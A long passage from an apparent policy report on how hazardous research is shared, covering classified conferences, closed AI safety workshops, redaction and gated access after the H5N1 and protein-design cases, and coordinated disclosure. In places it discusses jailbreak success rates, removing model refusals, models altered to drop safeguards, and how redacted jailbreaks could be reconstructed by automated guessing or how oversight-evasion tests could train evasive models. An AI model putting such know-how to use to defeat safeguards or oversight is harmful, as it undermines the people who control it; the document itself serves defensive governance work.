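A security clearance allows a speaker to hear classified information, but disclosing it to an audience requires separate permission. The speaker's company must get this permission in writing for each proposed disclosure from the agency responsible for the information, and give the sponsor a copy. Speakers must also tell the audience which parts of the talk are classified and at what level, so that listeners know what they are free to repeat.

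JANNAF's policy is "NO Paper, NO Publication Clearance, NO Podium". A releasing official, usually the government sponsor of the research, signs a form for each paper. Authors can sign for themselves only in a few cases, such as when they head the company that paid for the work. The form also specifies who may receive the paper and, separately, who may hear the talk. These limits range from any US person to staff of the Department of Defense and NASA only. For the more common limits, JANNAF doesn't check people at the door of each room, because everyone at the meeting already qualifies. Authors who want a tighter limit have to arrange it before the programme is printed.

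Organisers of AI safety meetings could use a similar form, with separate limits for the finding, the method and the working attacks. But the author's employer would naturally be the one to approve release, and it has a reason to hold back results that embarrass it.

Organisers separate sensitive talks from the others in several ways. One way is to hold them at a different site, as the Institute of Navigation (ION) will do at its Joint Navigation Conference (JNC) in June 2027. According to ION's *JNC Attendance and Clearance Requirements*, a convention centre in Kentucky will host a public exhibition and three days of technical sessions for US government staff and contractors. Buses will then take people with a SECRET clearance to an air force base for the last day.

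A MORS workshop on AI in Pittsburgh in April 2026 used one room for all its talks. The agenda lists three half-hour SECRET talks, closed to foreign nationals, held while everyone else was at lunch or having coffee (MORS, 2026). This arrangement requires few resources, but someone has to empty the room before each SECRET talk and make sure no secret material is left there afterwards.

An ordinary session on the same agenda included a talk on measuring and eliminating refusals in military language models. Classification protects government secrets, and a way to stop a model from refusing requests may not be one. Organisers of an AI safety meeting would probably want to review such a talk before it was given. They could therefore copy the military's procedures but would need their own criteria for deciding which talks to restrict.

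### Notes, devices and the public record

Speakers at a classified meeting may show their slides but not hand out copies. Participants may take notes, but notes on classified material are also classified and have to be stored and sent accordingly. The Department of Commerce's *Classified In House Gatherings Impromptu Meetings Checklist* (2022) tells staff to inspect the room at the end for anything left behind. Local participants can carry their notes back to the office, properly packaged, while staff mail everyone else's notes or send them over a classified network.

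The rules on devices cover more than telephones. AFCEA's *Prohibited Items*, a list for visitors to a site of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, also bans laptops, wireless earphones, fitness rings and key fobs that can store pictures. ION requires a security manager's letter, with the model and serial number, for any medical device with a wireless connection.

Unclassified meetings rely more on trust. JANNAF let participants at its Pittsburgh meeting read the papers online, on their own devices, until the proceedings appeared in a restricted database about 12 weeks later. It prohibited printing or copying, but anyone can photograph a screen, so the rule is mainly a reminder to honest people not to circulate the papers.

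The US regulation does not require a public summary of a classified meeting. It deals only with the announcement, which must be unclassified and may name the speakers and describe the topics in general terms. Organisers differ on how much more to reveal. JANNAF published an invitation listing the session titles, but restricted the detailed programme, which listed paper titles and authors, to people eligible to attend. MORS printed the titles and speakers of its three SECRET AI talks in full. A title can be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but without one outsiders don't know that the work exists or whom to ask about it.

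Closed meetings can also give credit. Each year MORS awards the Rist Prize for research with practical effects, and the work may be classified up to SECRET. A prize is some help to an analyst whose employer understands it, but a university that has never heard of the work will find it harder to judge.

An AI safety meeting would need a fuller public record than these, because many people who rely on its conclusions would not attend. The short adequacy statement that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for papers could also be used for talks. The speaker could draft it, and someone from another organisation could check that it neither reveals the method nor exaggerates the result.

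### The Los Alamos colloquium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build an American atomic bomb during the Second World War, restricted workers to the information their own jobs required. According to the Nuclear Museum, they could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. But at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the director J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia to solve difficult problems.

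Groves complained that the scientists talked too much about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer answered that the Los Alamos colloquium was good for morale. OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, describes a compromise that let scientists attend but not technicians. Groves also barred some subjects, including production schedules and engineering details from the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed that information.

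The Los Alamos case shows that a secret project can allow broad discussion among its scientists and still finish its work. It does not prove that the colloquium was responsible, because there was no comparable laboratory without one. The laboratory also had protection that a conference cannot copy, since attendees go home after a few days. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Guarding science*, soldiers guarded the entrances day and night, and residents had to register their travel plans.

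Even this protection failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, from passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments might have reduced what he learned from colleagues, but much of what he gave away came from his own work.

Los Alamos National Laboratory still holds classified colloquia. One held after the Covid-19 pandemic was about a replica of the Hiroshima bomb. Only staff with a high-level nuclear clearance could attend, and foreign nationals were excluded. That exclusion would have kept out Fuchs' British colleagues, who helped to design the wartime bombs.

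### The fusion conferences

In the early 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission paid several laboratories to work in secret on controlled fusion, the attempt to produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The work was secret partly because a fusion reactor might also have produced material for weapons. The teams met at classified conferences to compare their designs, most of which used magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas in place.

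At a meeting in Princeton in 1954, the physicist Edward Teller argued that some of these magnetic fields would not hold the gas, because any small bulge at its edge would grow until the gas escaped. He was right, and the problem affected several designs. The closed audience may have found this basic flaw because it included competing laboratories, which had a reason to question each other's work. An AI meeting attended only by one company and its contractors would lack this advantage.

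The United States and Britain declassified their fusion research in 1958, shortly before an international conference in Geneva where Soviet scientists also presented their work. The two sides had separately invented some of the same devices and encountered some of the same instabilities. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the rival already possessed much of the knowledge, so secrecy had brought little security. It had also deprived each side of the other's criticism for years.

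The comparison with AI is limited. Nobody had a working fusion reactor in 1958, so a rival who learned everything could do little with it immediately, whereas a working jailbreak is useful the day it leaks. The fusion case is a better guide for more general findings, such as why a training method fails. For those, organisers could set a date to reconsider whether a result still needs protection.

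### Invitation-only AI workshops

AI safety researchers already hold meetings with restricted attendance. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs alignment workshops alongside large conferences and asks prospective attendees to submit their interest. Its *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes an event for over 150 researchers on the day before ICLR, and its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes one for over 300 just before NeurIPS. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025) covers an event that FAR.AI helped to run, where about 200 people from AI companies, government agencies, think tanks and security teams discussed threats such as model theft.

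In each case the organisers published a summary that named the speakers and put recordings online. Restricting invitations therefore limits who can ask questions and meet people, but does not keep the talks confidential. Speakers have to leave out anything dangerous, as they would at an open conference.

This can work well. In San Diego, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though testers still succeeded against every system. The public can learn a good deal about the state of safeguards from those figures, which by themselves give an attacker no method. Another speaker had counted about 7,000 publicly available models altered to remove their safeguards. The public summary of his talk includes the search words that find them. Those words are easy to guess, so the harm is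 probably slight, but an editor with a screening checklist might have left them out.

Some sessions at such events stay private. After a separate policy conference in Washington, FAR.AI promised recordings from "on-the-record sessions", which implies that other sessions were off the record.

### The Chatham House rule

Many private policy meetings use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, which organisation the speaker came from or who else was there.

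The Chatham House Rule protects participants' identities but not the information they share. An engineer can admit that her company's tests are poor without being named in the press. But if she explains how to get past a model's safeguards, anyone present can publish the method as long as they don't identify her or any other participant. Organisers who want to keep the method secret need a separate confidentiality agreement.

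Even the rule's protection for speakers is limited. If only three or four companies could have run an experiment, a report of the result narrows down the source. The rule isn't legally binding by itself, so a person who breaks it mainly risks not being invited again. The rule also makes it harder for researchers to show that they had a result first, since listeners who pass it on must not name them.

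### Company and government groups

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. Company staff take part, and the public receives general reports on safety practices. Such an agreement can restrict how participants use the information, which the Chatham House rule does not.

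A closed forum works well for sharing a new jailbreak, because the people who hear about it can fix it. But a forum of large American companies leaves out many developers, especially those that are abroad or release model weights. Independent scientists also cannot check what or how much the members share.

Government institutes have their own network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from nine countries and the European Union. China was not among the founding members. Officials, technical staff and some invited outsiders attend. The members have published a joint mission statement and findings from joint tests of models, but each institute is still bound by its own country's secrecy laws and its agreements with developers. An institute that tested a model under such an agreement may therefore be unable to show its partners the evidence, even at a closed meeting.

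### Choosing topics for meetings between rivals

Vetting can do little when participants come from rival countries, since each side expects the other to report back, but the organisers can still control the agenda. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, give advice for unofficial dialogues between Americans and Chinese on the risks of advanced AI. ("Track II" is the diplomats' term for contacts between private citizens.) They look for subjects unlikely to cause either of two kinds of leak.

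The first risk is proliferation, which means helping the other side build more dangerous systems. Safety research can do this too. Besides reinforcement learning from human feedback, Guest and Williams mention research on how models work internally, which seems to have helped produce models that can handle longer texts.

Another risk is that a participant may disclose how advanced a country's AI is, either on purpose to build trust or by accident while explaining what a company is investing in. A rival who learns of a weakness could target it. Guest and Williams are less sure that disclosure would speed up an arms race. In one formal model they cite, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, but in a later one this happens only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

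They consider several subjects fairly safe:

- company practices such as outside audits and risk assessments before release
- national regulation, international institutions and limits that no developer should cross
- ways in which an AI accident or misuse could become a catastrophe
- technical methods that add little to a model's general abilities, such as detecting unusual behaviour or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact
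- tests of whether a model could evade human oversight.

For other dangerous-capability tests, they recommend discussing how to govern the tests rather than how to run them. This is sensible, because the details of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, whereas a test for evading oversight mostly helps developers keep control of their own systems. But the distinction is imperfect, because a developer could also use an oversight-evasion test to train a model that evades detection.

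In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues examine whether joint research between rivals would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They find that shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation, as may methods for verifying claims about AI, such as a claim that a developer is keeping an agreement. Both sides need to trust a verification method, so developing it jointly has a benefit that neither can get alone.

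Bucknall's group considers joint research, which exposes more than conversation does, and this may be why their list is shorter than Guest and Williams's. Neither list has had much public testing, and a leak at a private dialogue might never become known. Guest and Williams also leave out risks that don't come from the agenda, such as spies interested in the attendees.

### Weak points

Most rules for closed meetings apply to talks, but people also go to conferences for the conversations between sessions. JANNAF's Pittsburgh meeting included an evening of posters with a bar, and MORS had a social, a dinner and a five-kilometre run. Only registered participants could attend the JANNAF evening, which limits who can overhear, but people can easily forget over a drink that they have different rights to information. ION tells everyone in its public exhibition hall to discuss only what they could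 say in public. No one can monitor hundreds of conversations, so organisers depend on participants knowing exactly which facts are sensitive. Marking those facts clearly during talks probably helps more than giving a general warning at registration.

Rules on nationality are easy to apply, but they exclude much of the expertise in AI safety, which is spread across countries. At the San Diego workshop, a researcher from Peking University presented a way to find and reactivate hidden safety mechanisms in language models. JANNAF's rules would have excluded him, along with every British and Canadian speaker who lacked US citizenship. Checking each person's employer, purpose and record would be fairer and more precise, but it would take longer, and a private organiser has no access to the government files used for security clearances.

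Citizenship is a poor measure of trustworthiness, since citizens can leak information. Export law can still require organisers to exclude foreign researchers they would trust, including someone who may be best able to fix the flaw under discussion.

A small group may also overlook its own mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each listener independently has a 1% chance of noticing an error in a talk. An audience of 30 would then catch it about 26% of the time, and an audience of 300 about 95% of the time. In reality the extra listeners would probably add less than this, because people who trained together and use the same tools tend to miss the same things. Inviting more people also increases the chance of a leak. Organisers can get more criticism from the same number of seats by giving some to outsiders with different methods, such as a statistician or someone from a rival laboratory,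 and asking them to look for faults.

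## Redaction and gated access

A closed meeting helps only the people who attend. When outsiders need a result, for instance to prepare a defence, its authors can publish part of it. Redaction means removing specific details from a paper and publishing the rest. Gated access also gives the missing data or methods to applicants who pass a check of their identity and purpose.

Redaction alone is simpler than gated access because nobody has to guard the withheld material or judge applications, but it keeps the details from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. Gated access avoids this if some organisation is willing to decide who may see the material. In 2012 the US government could not find such an organisation for two papers on bird flu, and the journals eventually published both without the redactions that government advisers had first requested.

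### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu that seldom infects people and hardly ever spreads between them. But about 60% of the people known to have caught it by 2012 had died, and health officials feared that it might evolve to spread more easily. Two research groups funded by the US government investigated whether it could, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

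Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), his dramatic talk caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials on both sides of the Atlantic. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

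The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts with security clearances, how much the journals should publish. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal authority to stop the papers or require changes.

Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reports that all 23 members voted for redaction in December 2011. They wanted the papers to give the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a published explanation, the members described the possible harm as unusually great and their advice as unprecedented in the life sciences. They mainly feared deliberate misuse but, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, also worried about accidents in other laboratories that tried to repeat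 the work.

The government also promised to set up a secure way to pass the missing details to people who needed them for public health. The journals agreed to cooperate, but *Science* made its agreement conditional on a "written, transparent plan" for supplying every responsible scientist who asked. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers paused some of their experiments to give everyone time to find a solution.

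### The sharing system that nobody would run

The World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They included both lead researchers, editors from the two journals, the NSABB's chair Paul Keim, the US infectious disease chief Anthony Fauci, and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security.

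The WHO's report on the meeting, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), lists the problems a sharing system would have to solve. Someone would have to decide which applicants qualified, run the system, send the details securely and make sure recipients kept them secret. The likely recipients were laboratories in many countries with different laws. The participants agreed that nobody could build such a system quickly, and that redaction was therefore "not viable" for these two papers.

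They also doubted that redaction would keep much from an expert. Both groups had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what they had removed.

The meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, during which officials would explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety. Holtcamp describes a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials called for full publication. But CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported the same day that Keim and Fauci did not support full publication. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman told CIDRAP News that the group had reasons to lean towards openness, since it included many scientists and the WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement on sharing flu viruses. He considered how much safety is enough a question of values, which society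 should answer rather than experts with a stake in it.

The US government did no better. "No agency was willing to take it on," the NSABB member Ken Berns told Holtcamp. An American agency would also have struggled to control the details, because one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands and the journals had readers worldwide. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that no authority was both able and willing to decide who could receive the details.

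### The board's reversal

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. Members questioned the authors, heard unpublished data on the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing. They then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

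NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the reasons on each side. The table combines them with arguments from the board's earlier statement and the Geneva meeting.

| Issue | Case for full publication | Case for withholding details |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term misuse | Neither revised paper describes a virus that is both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Fouchier's paper appears to describe exactly that |
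| Watching for a natural pandemic | Laboratories can look for the same mutations in birds and people, and prepare vaccines | Wild viruses may evolve differently, and monitoring is too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spreads |
| International cooperation | Countries may stop working with the United States if it seems to be hiding health information | The benefits of sharing are unlikely to arrive soon |
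| Value of redaction | Experts can fill the gaps, and no system exists for sharing the details | The general conclusion warns the world without explaining how to make the virus |

Eighteen voting members had access to the whole paper, its author and a secret briefing, but they still disagreed about the facts. Their sharpest disagreement was over whether the paper described a virus that was dangerous in both respects. A conference should not expect confidential access to settle every argument about a hazardous paper.

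The board's official explanation was that the revised papers were less dangerous and more useful than the originals had seemed. Berns said that the failure to set up a system for sharing also played a part. Outsiders cannot tell which mattered more, because some of the evidence was secret. If the papers were fairly harmless, their publication is little evidence of whether redaction works. But if the lack of a system was decisive, a truly dangerous paper could have been published in full because no office existed to handle requests.

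The majority still advised Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would allow someone to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. The whole board also urged the government to quickly build a system for controlled access, because it expected other findings that would need one. On 20 April the US government accepted the board's advice on both papers, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's on 2 May.

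### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. According to a presentation hosted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), the American debate surprised the Dutch authorities, who saw an export licence as their only means of intervening. European export controls on goods and knowledge useful for weapons cover applied research but exempt fundamental research.

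On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Fouchier eventually applied for one under protest, as The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle* notes. Publishing without it could have led to up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. The government granted the permit on 27 April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), and *Science* published the paper in June.

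His employer went to court to overturn the requirement. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 (on 15 July according to Arms Control Law, 22 June according to UNODA). The appeal judges held that there had been no case to hear, because the medical centre already had its licence. They did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could require a licence for a scientific paper. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher whom Arms Control Law interviewed, thought scientists generally took this to mean that they still had to apply for a licence.

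The licence fit poorly with how scientists exchange results. Fouchier stopped discussing the contested details during the dispute, but he had already given his talk in Malta. Van der Bruggen found it slightly ridiculous to expect researchers to get a licence before speaking at a conference or sending an email. In his view, a paper in a purely Dutch journal formally needs no licence, although anyone abroad might read it online within minutes.

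### A toxin sequence withheld in 2013

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism made what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Botulism is a paralysing illness, and the toxin that causes it is one of the most poisonous substances known. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against the new type, so Barash and Arnon intended to withhold its gene sequence until a treatment existed. This was a much narrower piece of information than the H5N1 decisions had concerned a year and a half earlier.

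The case was well suited to redaction. A gene sequence is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, since a reader who knows that a new toxin exists still cannot guess the thousands of letters in it. The authors could also publish the sequence later with little effort.

The toxin turned out to be less alarming than it had seemed. In 2015, when the sequence was already public, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling two known types, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

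This does not make the original decision unreasonable, because the authors had to act on their own test results. But the secrecy made it harder for others to check the claim of danger it was based on. Scientists who wanted to test whether existing treatments worked needed the sequence or the bacteria, which the authors controlled. A gated system could have given a second laboratory access specifically to test the danger. If an AI developer withholds the details of a jailbreak because it defeats every known safeguard, the first people to receive the details should include someone who can verify that it does.

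Editors often have no rules for such decisions. Holtcamp reports that David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. Without a policy, editors have to weigh the government's concerns case by case. In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer.

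### The IBBIS access system

The system that the NSABB had wanted in 2012 finally appeared in a different branch of biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested the gene for a dangerous protein. *The Paraphrase Project*, a study by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025, found that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software no longer reliably recognised them. The researchers worked with four DNA companies to test and improve the software, and withheld the findings until the improved versions were in wide use.

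They then had to decide how much to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a consultation with government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything in the open so that others could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted more restraint. The researchers published the paper with a public supplement, and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Access works as follows:

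1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their employer and what they intend to do with the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software, so IBBIS can release one part without the rest.
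4. An approved applicant signs an agreement on how they may use the material, including a promise not to disclose it, and then receives it.

IBBIS can release material to everyone once the risk has fallen. If IBBIS closes, a trusted successor is to take over. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and handling requests indefinitely.

Almost every part of this answers a question that defeated the Geneva meeting.

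| Question | H5N1 in 2012 | IBBIS in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on applications? | No agency would | A committee of experts at IBBIS |
| Who qualifies? | People with a "legitimate need", not further defined | Scientists whose identity, employer and purpose the committee accepts |
| What can they get? | All the missing details or none | Material from the tier that IBBIS approves |
| What stops them passing it on? | Nothing agreed | A signed agreement |
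| Who pays, and for how long? | Not settled | Microsoft's endowment, without a time limit |
| When does everyone get it? | Not settled | When the risk has fallen |

IBBIS also had an easier task. The companies that most needed to know about the gap had already helped to close it, so few people urgently needed the withheld material. In 2012, by contrast, laboratories around the world wanted the H5N1 mutations immediately, to look for them in wild birds. As a private organisation, IBBIS could also use ordinary contracts, whereas a government agency would have had to decide which foreign officials to trust.

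Microsoft believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information before. It hopes other fields will copy the system, and naturally presents its own work favourably. Its account of the design omits figures on applications, approvals, refusals and waiting times, which readers need to judge whether the system works. The arrangement would amount to redaction if IBBIS approved very few applicants, and the committee would provide little protection if it approved nearly everyone.

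Medical databases restrict access to protect patients' privacy rather than to stop attacks, but they show what can go wrong when staff have to check each applicant. NIH's *FITBIR Data Access Request* (2026), which sets the rules for a database on brain injuries, gives the usual review time as 15 to 20 business days. The managers reject anyone who applies from a public email address, which is a quick way to check identity but shuts out independent researchers. PhysioNet, which distributes medical data, warned in *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) of significant delays because of staff changes in the group that handles applications. An endowment protects a system against running out of money, but experts who can judge a biosecurity application are hard to replace.

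The agreements could also make it harder to correct mistakes. If an approved scientist finds an error in the withheld code, she can tell the authors, but she may not be free to show other readers why a published conclusion is wrong. A good agreement would let her publish the existence of the error and its effect on the conclusion, after someone other than the original authors had checked that she revealed nothing dangerous. IBBIS would be an obvious choice to do this, although its endowment comes from the lead author's employer.

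As with the botulinum toxin, the size of the danger was uncertain when the authors restricted the details. A redesigned protein that gets past the software is dangerous only if it still works, and the original study had not tested this in the laboratory. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, reports later laboratory tests that used harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. Experiments of this kind can help IBBIS decide when to release the material.

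### When redaction fails

Redaction does little about an idea hazard, such as the news that something can be done. By the time the NSABB voted, everyone who followed flu research knew that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals. The DNA study raises the same problem. Its project page lists an internal Microsoft report from 2023 whose title refers to AI-assisted protein design for "evading hazard detection". The title is harmless now that companies have better software, but in 2023 it would have been enough to suggest a line of attack.

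In many AI safety papers, the finding alone can help attackers. If a paper reports that a single method defeats the safeguards of every leading model, attackers learn that such a method is worth searching for. If it reports that a certain model gives real help with weapons, they learn which model to try.

Experts can also reconstruct details that a paper omits. How long this takes depends on how many possibilities remain and how quickly they can test each one. Suppose a paper omits one detail and a knowledgeable reader can think of 20 equally likely candidates. Trying them in turn takes an average of (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5 attempts. If the paper omits three such details and the reader can test each separately, the average is 31.5. But if the method works only when all three are right, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, and the average is about 4,000 attempts.

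| What the authors remove | Average attempts | At two weeks each, in a laboratory | At one minute each, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detail | 10.5 | 21 weeks | 11 minutes |
| Three details that a reader can test separately | 31.5 | 63 weeks | 32 minutes |
| Three details that work only together | About 4,000 | About 150 years | Under 3 days |

Authors should therefore remove details that depend on each other, and should expect redaction to protect a laboratory procedure far better than a digital attack. A jailbreak belongs in the right-hand column because anyone with access to the model can test guesses automatically. The company that runs the model can slow this guessing by blocking accounts that make many suspicious attempts, unless people have downloaded the model. A capable language model may also considerably shorten the list of guesses to test, as with Bricman's hashed answers.

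Some parts of AI safety papers are much harder to guess. A reader cannot recreate a particular set of 2,000 test questions from the average score, or work out how a laboratory stores its most valuable files from a statement that auditors found a weakness. Redaction can work well for these details. Transcripts of dangerous answers are an intermediate case, because a paper can omit them but anyone with the same model and a way around its safeguards can produce new ones.

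Redaction comes too late if the full paper has already circulated. By the end of February 2012, editors, reviewers, the NSABB and the participants in Geneva had handled the H5N1 manuscripts, and any of them could have leaked a copy. Holtcamp considers it virtually impossible to control the spread of a paper once it has been written. Many AI papers have already circulated as preprints by the time a conference receives them.

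If the authors replace the preprint with a redacted version, they may make things worse, because anyone who saved the original can compare the two and see which passages the authors consider dangerous. If a full version is already online, a conference may do better to leave the paper alone and concentrate on warning the people who can fix the problem.

### Redacted risk reports from AI developers

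AI developers already use both methods for some of their most important safety documents. Anthropic has a policy of giving external reviewers a private version of its redacted risk reports, which resembles the arrangement in Geneva, where participants could compare the full and redacted papers. A reviewer with both versions of a risk report can check whether the redacted passages weaken its conclusion and whether they contain anything that needs to be secret.

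The public cannot tell whether a black bar hides a method of attack, a trade secret or an embarrassing result, so it depends on that reviewer. US agencies that release documents under the Freedom of Information Act normally mark how much they have removed and which legal exemption they relied on. Developers could similarly label each redaction with its reason and length, and the reviewer could confirm the labels. A label such as "security" or "commercial" would give an attacker almost no useful information.

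A fuller report is still the developer's own account of its tests. A reviewer who only reads it may catch an overstated conclusion but can easily miss a badly run test. To find that, the reviewer needs the raw results and preferably access to the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Stephen Casper and others arguing that even an auditor who can ask a model unlimited questions also needs to see inside it to audit it rigorously. Developers have reason to be careful about granting such access, since the model is their most valuable property.

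Visible redactions show readers that something is missing, but developers more often leave the information out of public documents entirely. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers who report that outside testers found the model gave no significant help with weapons almost never publish the test procedure or their reasons for choosing the threshold. Parts of the procedure may be dangerous to publish, but the reasons for a threshold will often be safe. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about their models.

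Developers can also design tests to avoid the need for redaction. To make results reproducible, Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents that people had checked, which removed the variation caused by daily changes to the live web. Avoiding redaction is much harder for weapons tests, but a developer could publish a set of harmless questions of similar difficulty. Outsiders could use these to check the scoring method, while approved reviewers ran the dangerous questions.

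Risk reports would also benefit from release provisions like those of IBBIS. Many redactions cover weaknesses that the developer will fix or models that it will eventually retire. A developer could review the redactions in each report once a year and restore whatever no longer needs protection. Outsiders would then learn, after some delay, whether the redacted passages justified the developer's conclusions.

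## Embargoes and coordinated disclosure

When an embargo ends, everyone gets the full result, including attackers, so the delay reduces harm only if someone uses it to prepare. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes a dinner in March 2019 at which AI researchers played the review panel of an imaginary company with a risky breakthrough. Participants raised the point that refusing to publish might delay similar work by only a few months or years, because other laboratories would probably produce it too. It could therefore be more useful to ask what defenders would do with the extra time.

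Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a software flaw causes 100 units of harm if no user has the repair, and proportionally less as the repair spreads. A few criminals already know the flaw, and cause 3 units of harm for every month that it stays secret. (In reality this figure would also fall as the repair spread.)

| Delay | Users with the repair | Total harm | Total harm if no repair exists |
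|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 month | 40% | 63 | 103 |
| 3 months | 90% | 19 | 109 |
| 6 months | 92% | 26 | 118 |
| 12 months | 94% | 42 | 136 |

Three months is the best of these delays. After that, few more users install the fix, while criminals continue their attacks. If no fix exists, waiting only adds harm, and the researchers have to decide whether to withhold the details permanently.

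### How coordinated disclosure works

Computer security researchers have a standard procedure for such delays, called coordinated disclosure (or responsible disclosure, an older name):

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker of the product, with enough evidence to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, and the two sides settle on a publication date.
3. The maker writes a repair, tests it and distributes it to users.
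4. The researcher publishes the flaw, usually when the repair is available. If the maker has done nothing by the deadline, the researcher normally publishes anyway.

The last step gives the maker a reason to act. Communications of the ACM (2013) puts the customary delay at six weeks for software and six months for hardware, which is harder to change once people have bought it. Organisations that handle many flaws have more exact rules. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that passes reports between researchers and makers, normally waits 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days, plus 30 more for users to install the repair if the maker releases it on time. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

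Security conferences allow this procedure. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the largest, has told authors that giving 45 to 90 days' notice before publication is consistent with their ethical duties. They do not have to report the flaw before they submit, so reviewers may read about a flaw that has not yet been fixed. The paper must explain what they have done or will do about the flaw, and the organisers may reject a paper that raises serious ethical concerns.

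Machine learning conferences could fit a similar delay into their existing calendars. If an author reported a jailbreak on 6 May, the NeurIPS 2026 paper deadline, a 90-day embargo would end on 4 August, seven weeks before the conference announced its decisions. But the author would not be able to post a preprint during the embargo.

### The Megamos Crypto case

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless the right key is present. Some of these keys contained a chip called Megamos Crypto, which relied on a secret encryption method. In 2012 three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege, found weaknesses that let them start several cars with a device that imitated the key. They had studied immobilisers because the local police told them that thieves were sometimes stealing cars in ways nobody could explain.

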